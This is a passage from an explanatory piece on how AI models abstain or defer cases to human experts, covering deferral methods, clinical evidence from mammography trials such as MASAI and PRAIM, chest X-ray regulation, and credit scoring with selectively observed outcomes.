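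Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. In autumn 2026, this share ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, but it isn't the selective risk, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 50% (10 of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly), and 11% of its 90 answers are wrong. Another model answers 20 correctly, answers 8 wrongly and declines 72. Its hallucination rate is lower, at 10% (8 of 80), but 29% of its 28 answers are wrong. A doctor who has just received an answer would be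 better off if it came from the first model.

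## Dividing cases between model and expert

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, as if the person who takes over were equally reliable on every case. Doctors find some cases much harder than others, and the model may struggle with different ones. The best way to divide the work depends on which kinds of cases the doctor and the model each tend to get wrong, and average scores don't show this.

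Suppose a clinic sorts 1,000 patients into three groups.

| Invented numbers | Patients | Model right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan, ordinary history | 700 | 97% | 93% |
| Blurred scan | 200 | 70% | 60% |
| Clear scan, unusual history | 100 | 80% | 95% |

The model alone diagnoses 899 patients correctly, and the doctor alone 866. If the model abstains on the blurred scans, where it is least reliable, the total falls to 879, because the doctor is even less accurate on them. If it instead refers patients with an unusual history to the doctor, the total rises to 914. So a doctor who is less accurate than the model on average can still improve the result by taking the cases where the doctor is more accurate.

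### Training a model to hand over cases

Learning to defer means training a rule that sends each case to the model or to an expert, taking the expert's own errors into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed the basic objective. Let s be 1 if the system hands over a case and 0 if the model answers it. Training then tries to minimise the sum, over all cases, of:

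(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss

Selective prediction uses the same formula with a constant in place of the expert's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the expert does equally well on every case. In their example, a model often fails to recognise melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should still answer when it suspects one.

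Madras and colleagues tested the method on court and health records. They simulated the experts with classifiers that had one more fact about each person than the model did. In one test they reversed about 30% of the expert's answers for a subgroup, such as younger defendants, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still beat both the model and the expert, because they handed over more cases from the group on which the expert was reliable. However, the extra fact about defendants was whether they had later committed a violent crime, which gave the expert the correct answer for those who had. The experiment shows that the method can identify the cases on which an expert is reliable, but not how much a hospital or court would gain from using it.

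Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule for minimising errors. The system should defer when:

probability that the expert is right ≥ probability that the model's preferred answer is right

Both probabilities are for cases that look like the present one to the model. The difficulty is in training a model to follow this rule, because a small change to a network usually leaves its number of errors unchanged, which gives the training algorithm nothing to work with. Mozannar and Sontag solve this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and minimising a smoother quantity:

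−log(probability given to the right answer) − e × log(probability given to "defer")

Here e is 1 if the expert got the training case right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in one kind of case, 70% of patients have disease A, 30% have disease B, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model outputs 39% (0.7/1.8) for A, 17% (0.3/1.8) for B and 44% (0.8/1.8) for "defer". "Defer" has the highest share, so the case goes to the expert. Dividing by 1.8 makes the outputs add up to 100% without changing their order, so a flexible enough model with enough data will learn the best rule. Madras and colleagues' loss lacks this guarantee, and in one of Mozannar and Sontag's image tests it produced a system that never deferred.

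In a test on small photographs of animals and vehicles, Mozannar and Sontag used labels from real people as the expert's answers. The people were right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system was right 96.3% of the time. Within that system, the model answered 52% of the cases, with 99.2% accuracy. A simpler method, which estimates the model's and the expert's reliability separately and gives each case to whichever is higher, reached 95.1%, no better than the people alone.

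Combining a model with an expert can also be less fair than using either alone. In a test on detecting abusive tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated expert and 45 points when Mozannar and Sontag combined the two with the simpler method.

Most hospitals have several doctors a model could defer to. The best rule then compares the model with whichever doctor is most likely to be right, but having several experts makes training harder. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, a training case that nine experts get right has ten times the weight of one that they all get wrong. Rewarding only one correct expert per case removes this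 imbalance, but it can teach the system to ignore a specialist who is often right. Montreuil and colleagues avoid both problems by estimating each expert's accuracy separately.

### CoDoC

All of these methods train the diagnostic model, which a hospital usually can't do with a commercial product. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed a system called CoDoC that leaves the model unchanged. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the model or the clinicians do better at each score, and smooths the estimates because few of the patients have the disease. It then refers new cases to clinicians when the scores are in a range where it estimates that clinicians do better. The hospital can choose how to trade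 missed cancers against false alarms.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British breast screening records from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the table, CoDoC refers cases to the usual two readers, with arbitration if needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
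| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The model alone was worse than the readers on both measures, but the combination at the last setting was slightly better than the readers on both. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. The fall in false positives calculated from the table's rounded rates is smaller, about a fifth (from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women).

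CoDoC did less well with tuberculosis, where it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have helped significantly. Because CoDoC uses only the confidence score, it can't distinguish between two patients with the same score, even if a doctor would do much better on one of them. In the invented clinic, it could identify the patients with an unusual history only if the model gave them unusual scores.

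Whether the model or the expert is better sometimes depends on the disease. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at diagnosing early scarring of the liver. Dividing the scans between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

### How a weaker model can help a better radiologist

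In rule-out triage, as with TRUST, people read only the cases that the model hasn't closed as normal. A screening centre therefore recalls a woman only if both the model and the radiologist flag her. The model can prevent false alarms and can miss cancers that the radiologist would have found, but it can't find additional cancers. The balance between false alarms avoided and cancers missed depends on how the model's errors overlap with the radiologist's.

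Suppose a radiologist flags 85% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women. The model sends the radiologist 95% of the women with cancer and 50% of the healthy ones.

| How the errors overlap (invented numbers) | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80.75% | 5% |
| The model closes only cancers that the radiologist would also miss | 85% | 5% |
| The model closes only healthy women whom the radiologist would also clear | 80.75% | 10% |

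In the second row, using the model halves the false alarms without missing more cancers. In the third, using it misses more cancers and prevents no false alarms, although the model's own sensitivity and specificity are the same.

In several standard models of how two tests' scores vary together, a rule-out pair does better when the scores are more correlated among diseased patients and less correlated among healthy ones, as Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. The reverse holds for rule-in, where a positive result from either test is enough for a recall.

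They tested the theory on mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta, where the model was weaker than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.789 against 0.847. The correlation between their scores was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for the others, the favourable pattern. With the model set to close 70% of the images without cancer, the combined estimated ROC curve was above the radiologists' own at false-alarm rates below about 15%. In a Swedish dataset, where the model was the stronger reader, letting it close about half of the healthy women's examinations raised a radiologist's specificity by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on breast density, and lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 points.

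The Emory curves rest partly on assumptions. Mastrianni and colleagues had only one average operating point for the radiologists, so they filled in the rest by assuming a curve shaped like the model's. They also assumed that radiologists would keep the same threshold for recall, an assumption Mastrianni and colleagues consider unlikely to hold. A radiologist who knows that the model has removed the clearly normal cases may be quicker to recall the women who remain.

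Overlap in errors matters just as much when either the person or the system can flag a hazard. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates that if a person notices 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI system notices 70%, both will miss only 6%. This figure assumes that their errors are independent. If the system misses every hazard that the person misses, together they still miss 20%. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people follow the system uncritically.

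### Experts whose accuracy changes

A doctor's accuracy can change during the day, so a deferral rule based on last year's records may be wrong for the same doctor this afternoon. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their system learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session and combines this with the expert's recent results to predict current accuracy. It hands over fewer cases when the predicted accuracy is low.

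On chest X-rays, this raised the average AUC from 0.792 with an ordinary deferral rule to 0.837. But the radiologist was simulated, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated the effect of fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. They also replayed the recorded answers of three people who had labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, and the smallest gain could be due to chance.

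Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. This is encouraging for medicine, where feedback is slow. But a system without feedback can't detect an unusual change, such as a doctor who is ill. Even with feedback, it learns only about the cases it hands over, so if it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it won't detect when the doctor has recovered.

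### What people do when the model abstains

CoDoC's results come from past records, in settings that Google DeepMind (2023) described as hypothetical. The calculation assumes that when the model passes a case to doctors, they decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Most of the same researchers had run the earlier experiment on heatmaps and biased models.

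Each clinician worked through nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether to treat each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They did the first three cases without AI. In the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

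The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which 28 of the 135 predictions to withhold. The model was right on only about 10% of those 28. A real system would be much worse at identifying its own errors. The clinicians in this group also had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only decisions about the 28 withheld predictions.

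| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the condition but went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions made clinicians significantly less accurate, increasing both unnecessary and missed treatments. Abstention removed the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

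The increase in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition only with no AI, so the recovery from 50% to 55% is also uncertain. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain some of the decline. The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, for which the researchers report similar trends.

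Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. Or they may have concentrated on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. Both explanations depend on the model giving predictions for some of a patient's possible conditions and not others. CoDoC defers the whole case to the clinician, which might reduce these problems. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which withholding the entire output did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

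Experience with decision-support tools may also help. The rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

Effects of this size can cancel much of the benefit of deferral. In the invented clinic, handing the 100 patients with an unusual history to the doctor gained 15 correct diagnoses. If the doctor's accuracy on those patients fell by 7 percentage points, as the clinicians' accuracy did here, the gain would be only 8.

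### Showing people every prediction

Many hospitals show the doctor every prediction as advice instead of dividing the cases between model and doctor. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes the model's mistakes harder to catch. Doctors can also ignore good advice.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed experiments that combined people with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. If a hospital's model outscores its doctors, showing them its output could therefore give worse results than using the model alone.

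An experiment with radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) helps explain why. The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Shared errors change how much weight each deserves, as the earlier calculations of disagreements showed. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the model or to a radiologist working without it.

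Language models have produced similar results. In a randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians who could use it. But when GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers wrote its prompts, so part of its advantage may have come from skilled prompting.

The gap can be even larger for people without medical training. Researchers at Oxford gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The chatbots usually identified a relevant condition when they received the full scenario. But people who used them did no better than a control group using their normal sources, partly because the chatbot users left out important details or didn't pick the right suggestion. A chatbot's exam score is therefore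 a poor predictor of how well its users will do.

Some recent studies are more encouraging. Radpour cites prospective cohort research in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% with AI support, although other changes could have contributed because the research was not randomised. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) had an AI system and a person read photographs of the retina independently, with arbitration. This greatly reduced the human workload, and accuracy was comparable to that of two human readers in some settings. Randomised mammography trials have also found that AI can save reading time without reducing the number of cancers detected.

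### Keeping the fallback expert competent

Deferral works only as long as the people who receive the cases remain good at them. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland raised the concern that they may lose that skill. After endoscopists there began using AI that highlights possible polyps, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients when working without it than they had before it was introduced.

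The study was observational and compared two periods, so the patients or working conditions may have changed between them. Critics pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen sharply, which could have left the endoscopists more tired. They also doubted that very experienced doctors would lose their skills within a few months. The study is therefore a reason to look for skill loss, but weak evidence of its size.

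Even if doctors lose no skill on any type of case, deferral changes which cases they see. A doctor who reads only the scans a model passes on gets little practice with ordinary ones and may lose the sense of what normal looks like. Records of doctors' performance from before the model was introduced would then be a poor basis for deciding which cases to give them.

A hospital could check for this by having doctors read a random sample of cases without the model and comparing their accuracy with their earlier results. If a doctor used to be right 95% of the time, the hospital would need about 190 such cases, with known diagnoses, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%.

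## Radiology: from computer-aided detection to reports without a radiologist

Since the late 1990s, radiologists have used software to look for cancer on mammograms, so there is a long record of what happened when hospitals acted on promising test results. The software at first marked spots for a radiologist to check, and it now closes some cases without a radiologist reading them.

### Computer-aided detection

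Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for mammography in 1998. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

Much of the early evidence came from reader studies, in which radiologists read a prepared set of mammograms with and without the marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. For 31 of these women, an earlier reader had seen nothing wrong and cancer had appeared before the next screening. With CAD, the radiologists caught the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

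That trade looks reasonable in the study, with about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found, because a quarter of the women had cancer. If the same changes occurred in a screening programme where 0.6% of women have it, there would be about 117 extra false recalls per extra cancer.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied CAD in practice, using 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted it. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the cancer detection rate stayed the same, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. Sensitivity rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. MDedge reports that the increase came mostly from detecting carcinoma in situ, which has not spread into surrounding tissue, rather than invasive cancer.

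A follow-up study of 1.6 million mammograms included 25 centres where radiologists had had more time to get used to the software, with an average of 27.5 months of CAD use. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at these centres fell by only half a percentage point, but sensitivity still did not improve. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD for digital mammograms either.

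One likely explanation is the number of false marks. In the reader study, CAD averaged 2.8 marks per woman and marked something on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms. At that rate, a radiologist in a screening programme would have to consider more than 450 marks for each woman with cancer, and could easily dismiss the right one. Automation bias may also have contributed. CAD marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 women who had it, so a radiologist reassured by the absence of a mark could have missed the other 15.

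The result may also depend on how a country organises screening. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while in Britain two people do. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised British trial, was more favourable to CAD and concluded that one reader using it could be an alternative to two readers.

### A better score on old mammograms

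In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network had outperformed radiologists on past mammograms from Britain and the United States. *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology* describes the model's performance in replacing a British second reader as only non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance.

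Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected later that year that the paper gave too little detail about the code for others to reproduce the work. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out another problem, which affects all studies of old scans, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If the AI flags a woman whose doctors did not recall her, nobody knows what further tests would have found.

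Long follow-up partly solves this, because many missed cancers eventually appear. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested an updated version of Google's system on mammograms from 115,973 British women, with 39 months of follow-up. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. They counted the specificity as non-inferior using a margin of five percentage points. The first readers flagged 4.8% of healthy women, so a system that flagged almost twice as many could also have met it.

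The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The system ranked the mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, but the researchers had chosen its threshold using scans from 2016, and the new scans were from 2023. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A centre that had relied on the retrospective score alone would have started by flagging two to three times as many women as its first readers did.

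### Replacing the second reader

The London study by Warren and colleagues used the same version of the system as a second reader. Before arbitration, the pathway with AI flagged 32.4% of interval cancers (those that appear between screenings), compared with 15.4% for the all-human pathway. After human arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The AI could have brought many diagnoses forward, but arbitration removed most of that advantage.

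The readers had reasons for their caution. When the AI recalled a healthy woman and the case went to arbitration, they overruled the AI 74% of the time. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable for women with earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse.

Using the AI reduced ordinary readings by 46%, after accounting for scans it could not process, but increased arbitrations by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, total reading time still falls by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second.

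The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, also provides evidence from live screening. One radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a 95% interval from no difference to 9% more. They recalled 4% fewer women.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

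The main results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) used interval cancers as the main outcome because they show what screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
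| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20 that the trial had set for non-inferiority, so the AI group passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

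The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Most of it came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the higher detection rate would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

Screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis, and detecting them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 afterwards. Some of the remaining difference may appear as fewer cancers at the next screening round, and some may be overdiagnosis. The European panel thinks the extra detection was probably beneficial, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and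 had not reached the lymph nodes.

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, but at least one radiologist still read each mammogram, with the AI's marks available as support. The trial is good evidence for letting a model decide when a second reading is unnecessary, but it did not test letting a model decide that no radiologist needs to read a mammogram.

### PRAIM and the scans tagged as normal

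The German PRAIM study came closer to testing this. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites that used software from the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist read one of these suspicious mammograms as normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

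Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. Radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use Vara's viewer, so women were not assigned at random. The radiologists often chose after Vara's worklist had shown them which scans had the normal tag. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether they had the normal tag.

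The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the AI group had the higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a comparison in which the AI could have had no effect. The average difference in cancer detection was 0.8%, reassuringly close to zero, but the 95% interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The 17.6% increase in detection is therefore likely to be real, but its size is less certain than it would be from a randomised trial of this scale.

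Radiologists in the AI group also read the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, and these readings led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

Those 20 cancers may understate what careful reading would find. They amount to one per 7,700 tagged scans, while radiologists in the comparison group found 25, or one per 4,300. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance, and the two groups of scans differed, but it is also what we would expect if the tag made radiologists less careful. Radiologists using Vara's viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

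Neither figure includes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The minimum follow-up was 200 days, too short to count interval cancers as MASAI did.

### A certificate for unread mammograms

In October 2025, Vara received a European CE certificate that allows its software to act as an independent second reader (Vara, 2025). On 2 September 2026, it announced another, for what it calls autonomous triage. Under this certificate, the software can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, and at least one radiologist reads all the others. Vara (2026) says it is the first such certificate for breast imaging. The certificate covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026).

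Constantin also objects that Vara's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode. In PRAIM, the normal tag was advice, and radiologists could still recall a woman whose scan was tagged normal. Under the certificate, that tag is the decision. Vara calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence for the certificate, but PRAIM's results for unread scans come from a calculation.

The calculation is better evidence than it may sound, because PRAIM measured the main harm of leaving a scan unread, which is missing what a radiologist would have found. Radiologists found 45 cancers in the 262,055 tagged scans, or 1.6% of all the cancers in the study. A retrospective Norwegian study found similar results with a different AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the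 cancers found at screening.

But the calculation, like Mastrianni and colleagues' curves, assumes that radiologists would keep the same threshold for recall. Removing the tagged scans would more than double the share of women with cancer among those left, from 0.6% to 1.4%. Radiologists could respond by lowering their threshold, which would shrink the predicted fall in recalls. The calculation also assumes that the software keeps performing as it did, although Vara updated its AI models three times during the study and hospitals replace their scanners.

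To deal with such changes, Vara added a monitoring system called ATMON. It sets the threshold at each site and tracks the scanners, daily performance signals, and rates of recall and cancer detection. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything. Vara compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots.

This kind of monitoring should catch a problem like the one in London, where the share of flagged women was far too high from the start. It is much less likely to quickly catch a modest rise in missed cancers, because a typical PRAIM site found only about 12 cancers a month. Pooling results from many sites would help if the fault affected them all, but not if it came from one site's new scanner.

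Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, but says the certificate will make larger prospective studies possible. National rules are also an obstacle to adoption, since Germany's guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram and Britain's programme requires two human readers.

### Chest X-rays and American regulators

In April 2022, The Verge reported that software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit had received European certification (a CE mark) to report healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. Another company, behold.ai, said it had received clearance in 2020 to diagnose normal chest X-rays, but British regulators required a radiologist to review each decision. In Britain, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* says that centres already using such software on patients referred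 by their family doctors may continue only with clinician review and as part of an evaluation.

Declaring a chest X-ray normal is in some ways harder than declaring a mammogram normal. Breast screening looks for one disease in women without symptoms, whereas a chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, and many of the patients are already ill. Software may also rely on shortcuts, such as detecting a chest drain rather than the condition it treats. Plesner and colleagues reported encouraging results for AI at a cautious threshold, but their study was retrospective.

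In the United States, the FDA has approved autonomous AI for detecting diabetic eye disease, so it does not object to autonomy in principle. Its clearances for chest X-ray software have been more limited. In April 2025, it cleared Annalise Enterprise as "triage and notification software" (FDA, 2025). Another such tool, HealthPNX, only alerts radiologists to X-rays they may want to read sooner, according to a summary by Innolitics. If a tool like this misses something, a radiologist still reads the X-ray at its normal place in the queue, whereas a miss by an autonomous system may mean the patient goes home without a radiologist having read the X-ray.

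### What evidence each step had

| What the software does | Who still reads the scan | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marks suspicious spots (CAD) | Usually one radiologist in the US | Reader studies at first; later studies of American practice found more false alarms and no clear benefit |
| Replaces the second reader | One person, with arbitration | Studies of old scans, including Warren and colleagues; one Swedish prospective study |
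| Decides whether one or two people read | At least one radiologist | A randomised trial with two years of follow-up (MASAI) |
| Tags normal mammograms and warns about suspicious ones | Two radiologists | A large study without randomisation (PRAIM) |
| Closes clearly normal mammograms | Nobody | A calculation from PRAIM; studies of old scans |
| Closes normal chest X-rays | Nobody | Studies of old scans |

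The evidence is strongest for having a radiologist read every scan, and weaker for letting some scans go unread. A randomised trial of unread mammograms could help, but it would have to be much larger than MASAI. In PRAIM's comparison group, radiologists found about 0.12 cancers per 1,000 women screened in scans tagged as normal. If all of these had gone unread and become interval cancers, MASAI's standard rate of 1.76 per 1,000 would have risen by 7% to about 1.88, or about seven more cancers in a group of 53,000 women. MASAI could not have detected this increase, since its results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The unread arrangement could even meet MASAI's 20% margin for non-inferiority while those seven women were diagnosed later. Whether removing more than half of the radiologists' reading would justify those later diagnoses is a question of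 values that a larger trial would not settle.

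## Credit: scoring models and loan officers

Lenders have let statistical models approve and refuse applicants for decades, while screening programmes still debate whether a mammogram may go unread by a person. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the best-known scoring company, now called FICO, in 1956. Credit therefore offers a longer record of deference to models than medicine does, and that record includes what happened when conditions changed.

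### How a score becomes a decision

To build a score, developers take past loans, collect what the lender knew about each borrower at the time, and fit a formula that predicts who defaulted. Typical inputs are missed payments, current debts and the length of the credit history. The developers then convert the predicted odds into points. Suppose 600 points mean that 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and every extra 20 points doubles those odds (invented numbers):

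score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds of repayment / 30)

At 640 points the odds of repayment are 120 to 1, so the risk of default falls from 3.2% to 0.8%. The lender sets its cutoff by comparing the gain from a repaid loan with the loss from a default. If these are $300 and $6,000, lending is profitable only when the odds are better than 20 to 1, at scores above about 588.

American car lenders also use a form of abstention, as Khoei (2025) describes in *When Models Fail*. Software approves the clearly good applications, rejects the clearly bad ones, and sends the rest to a credit analyst, along with any that have missing or contradictory data. The analyst doesn't see all the factors the software used and judges the application afresh.

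Lending suited models long before medicine did. A large lender decides thousands of similar applications, and the borrowers' payments later show which loans were mistakes, whereas checking a diagnosis may require a biopsy. The lender can also measure its errors in money and charge enough interest to cover them, but a hospital can't make up for a missed cancer by charging other patients more. The lender can do this without knowing which borrowers will default. If it makes 10,000 loans with a 4% risk each, and the defaults are independent, it can expect between about 360 and 440 defaults.

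Pooling protects the lender but not the applicant. Refusing a creditworthy person costs the lender $300 in this example, but that person may lose the chance to buy a home or the car they need for work.

### The missing answers

A lender sees whether borrowers repay only for the loans it grants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it undermines the usual test of a model. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on paper. A loan officer phones their employers and lends only to those with a secure job, but nobody records what the employers said.

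| Invented numbers | Applicants | Officer's decision | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 300 | Grant | 9 (3%) |
| Insecure job | 700 | Refuse | 140 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | 149 (14.9%) |

A model trained on the 300 loans predicts that 3% of applicants like these will default. It would pass a test on loans held back from the 300, because 3% is the correct rate for people the officer approved. The lender then replaces the officer with the model, which approves all 1,000 applicants. With a $300 profit on each repaid loan and a $6,000 loss on each default, the lender expects to make $111,000 but loses $638,700.

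A loan officer's mistaken refusals are harder to discover than mistaken approvals, because applicants who are refused have no loan to repay or default on. A model trained on the officer's decisions might repeat those refusals.

In real data, applicants whose outcomes are unknown can be most of the total. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 applications to the online lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans that year and rejected 337,277 applications. Of the issued loans, 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all applicants could have been anything from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

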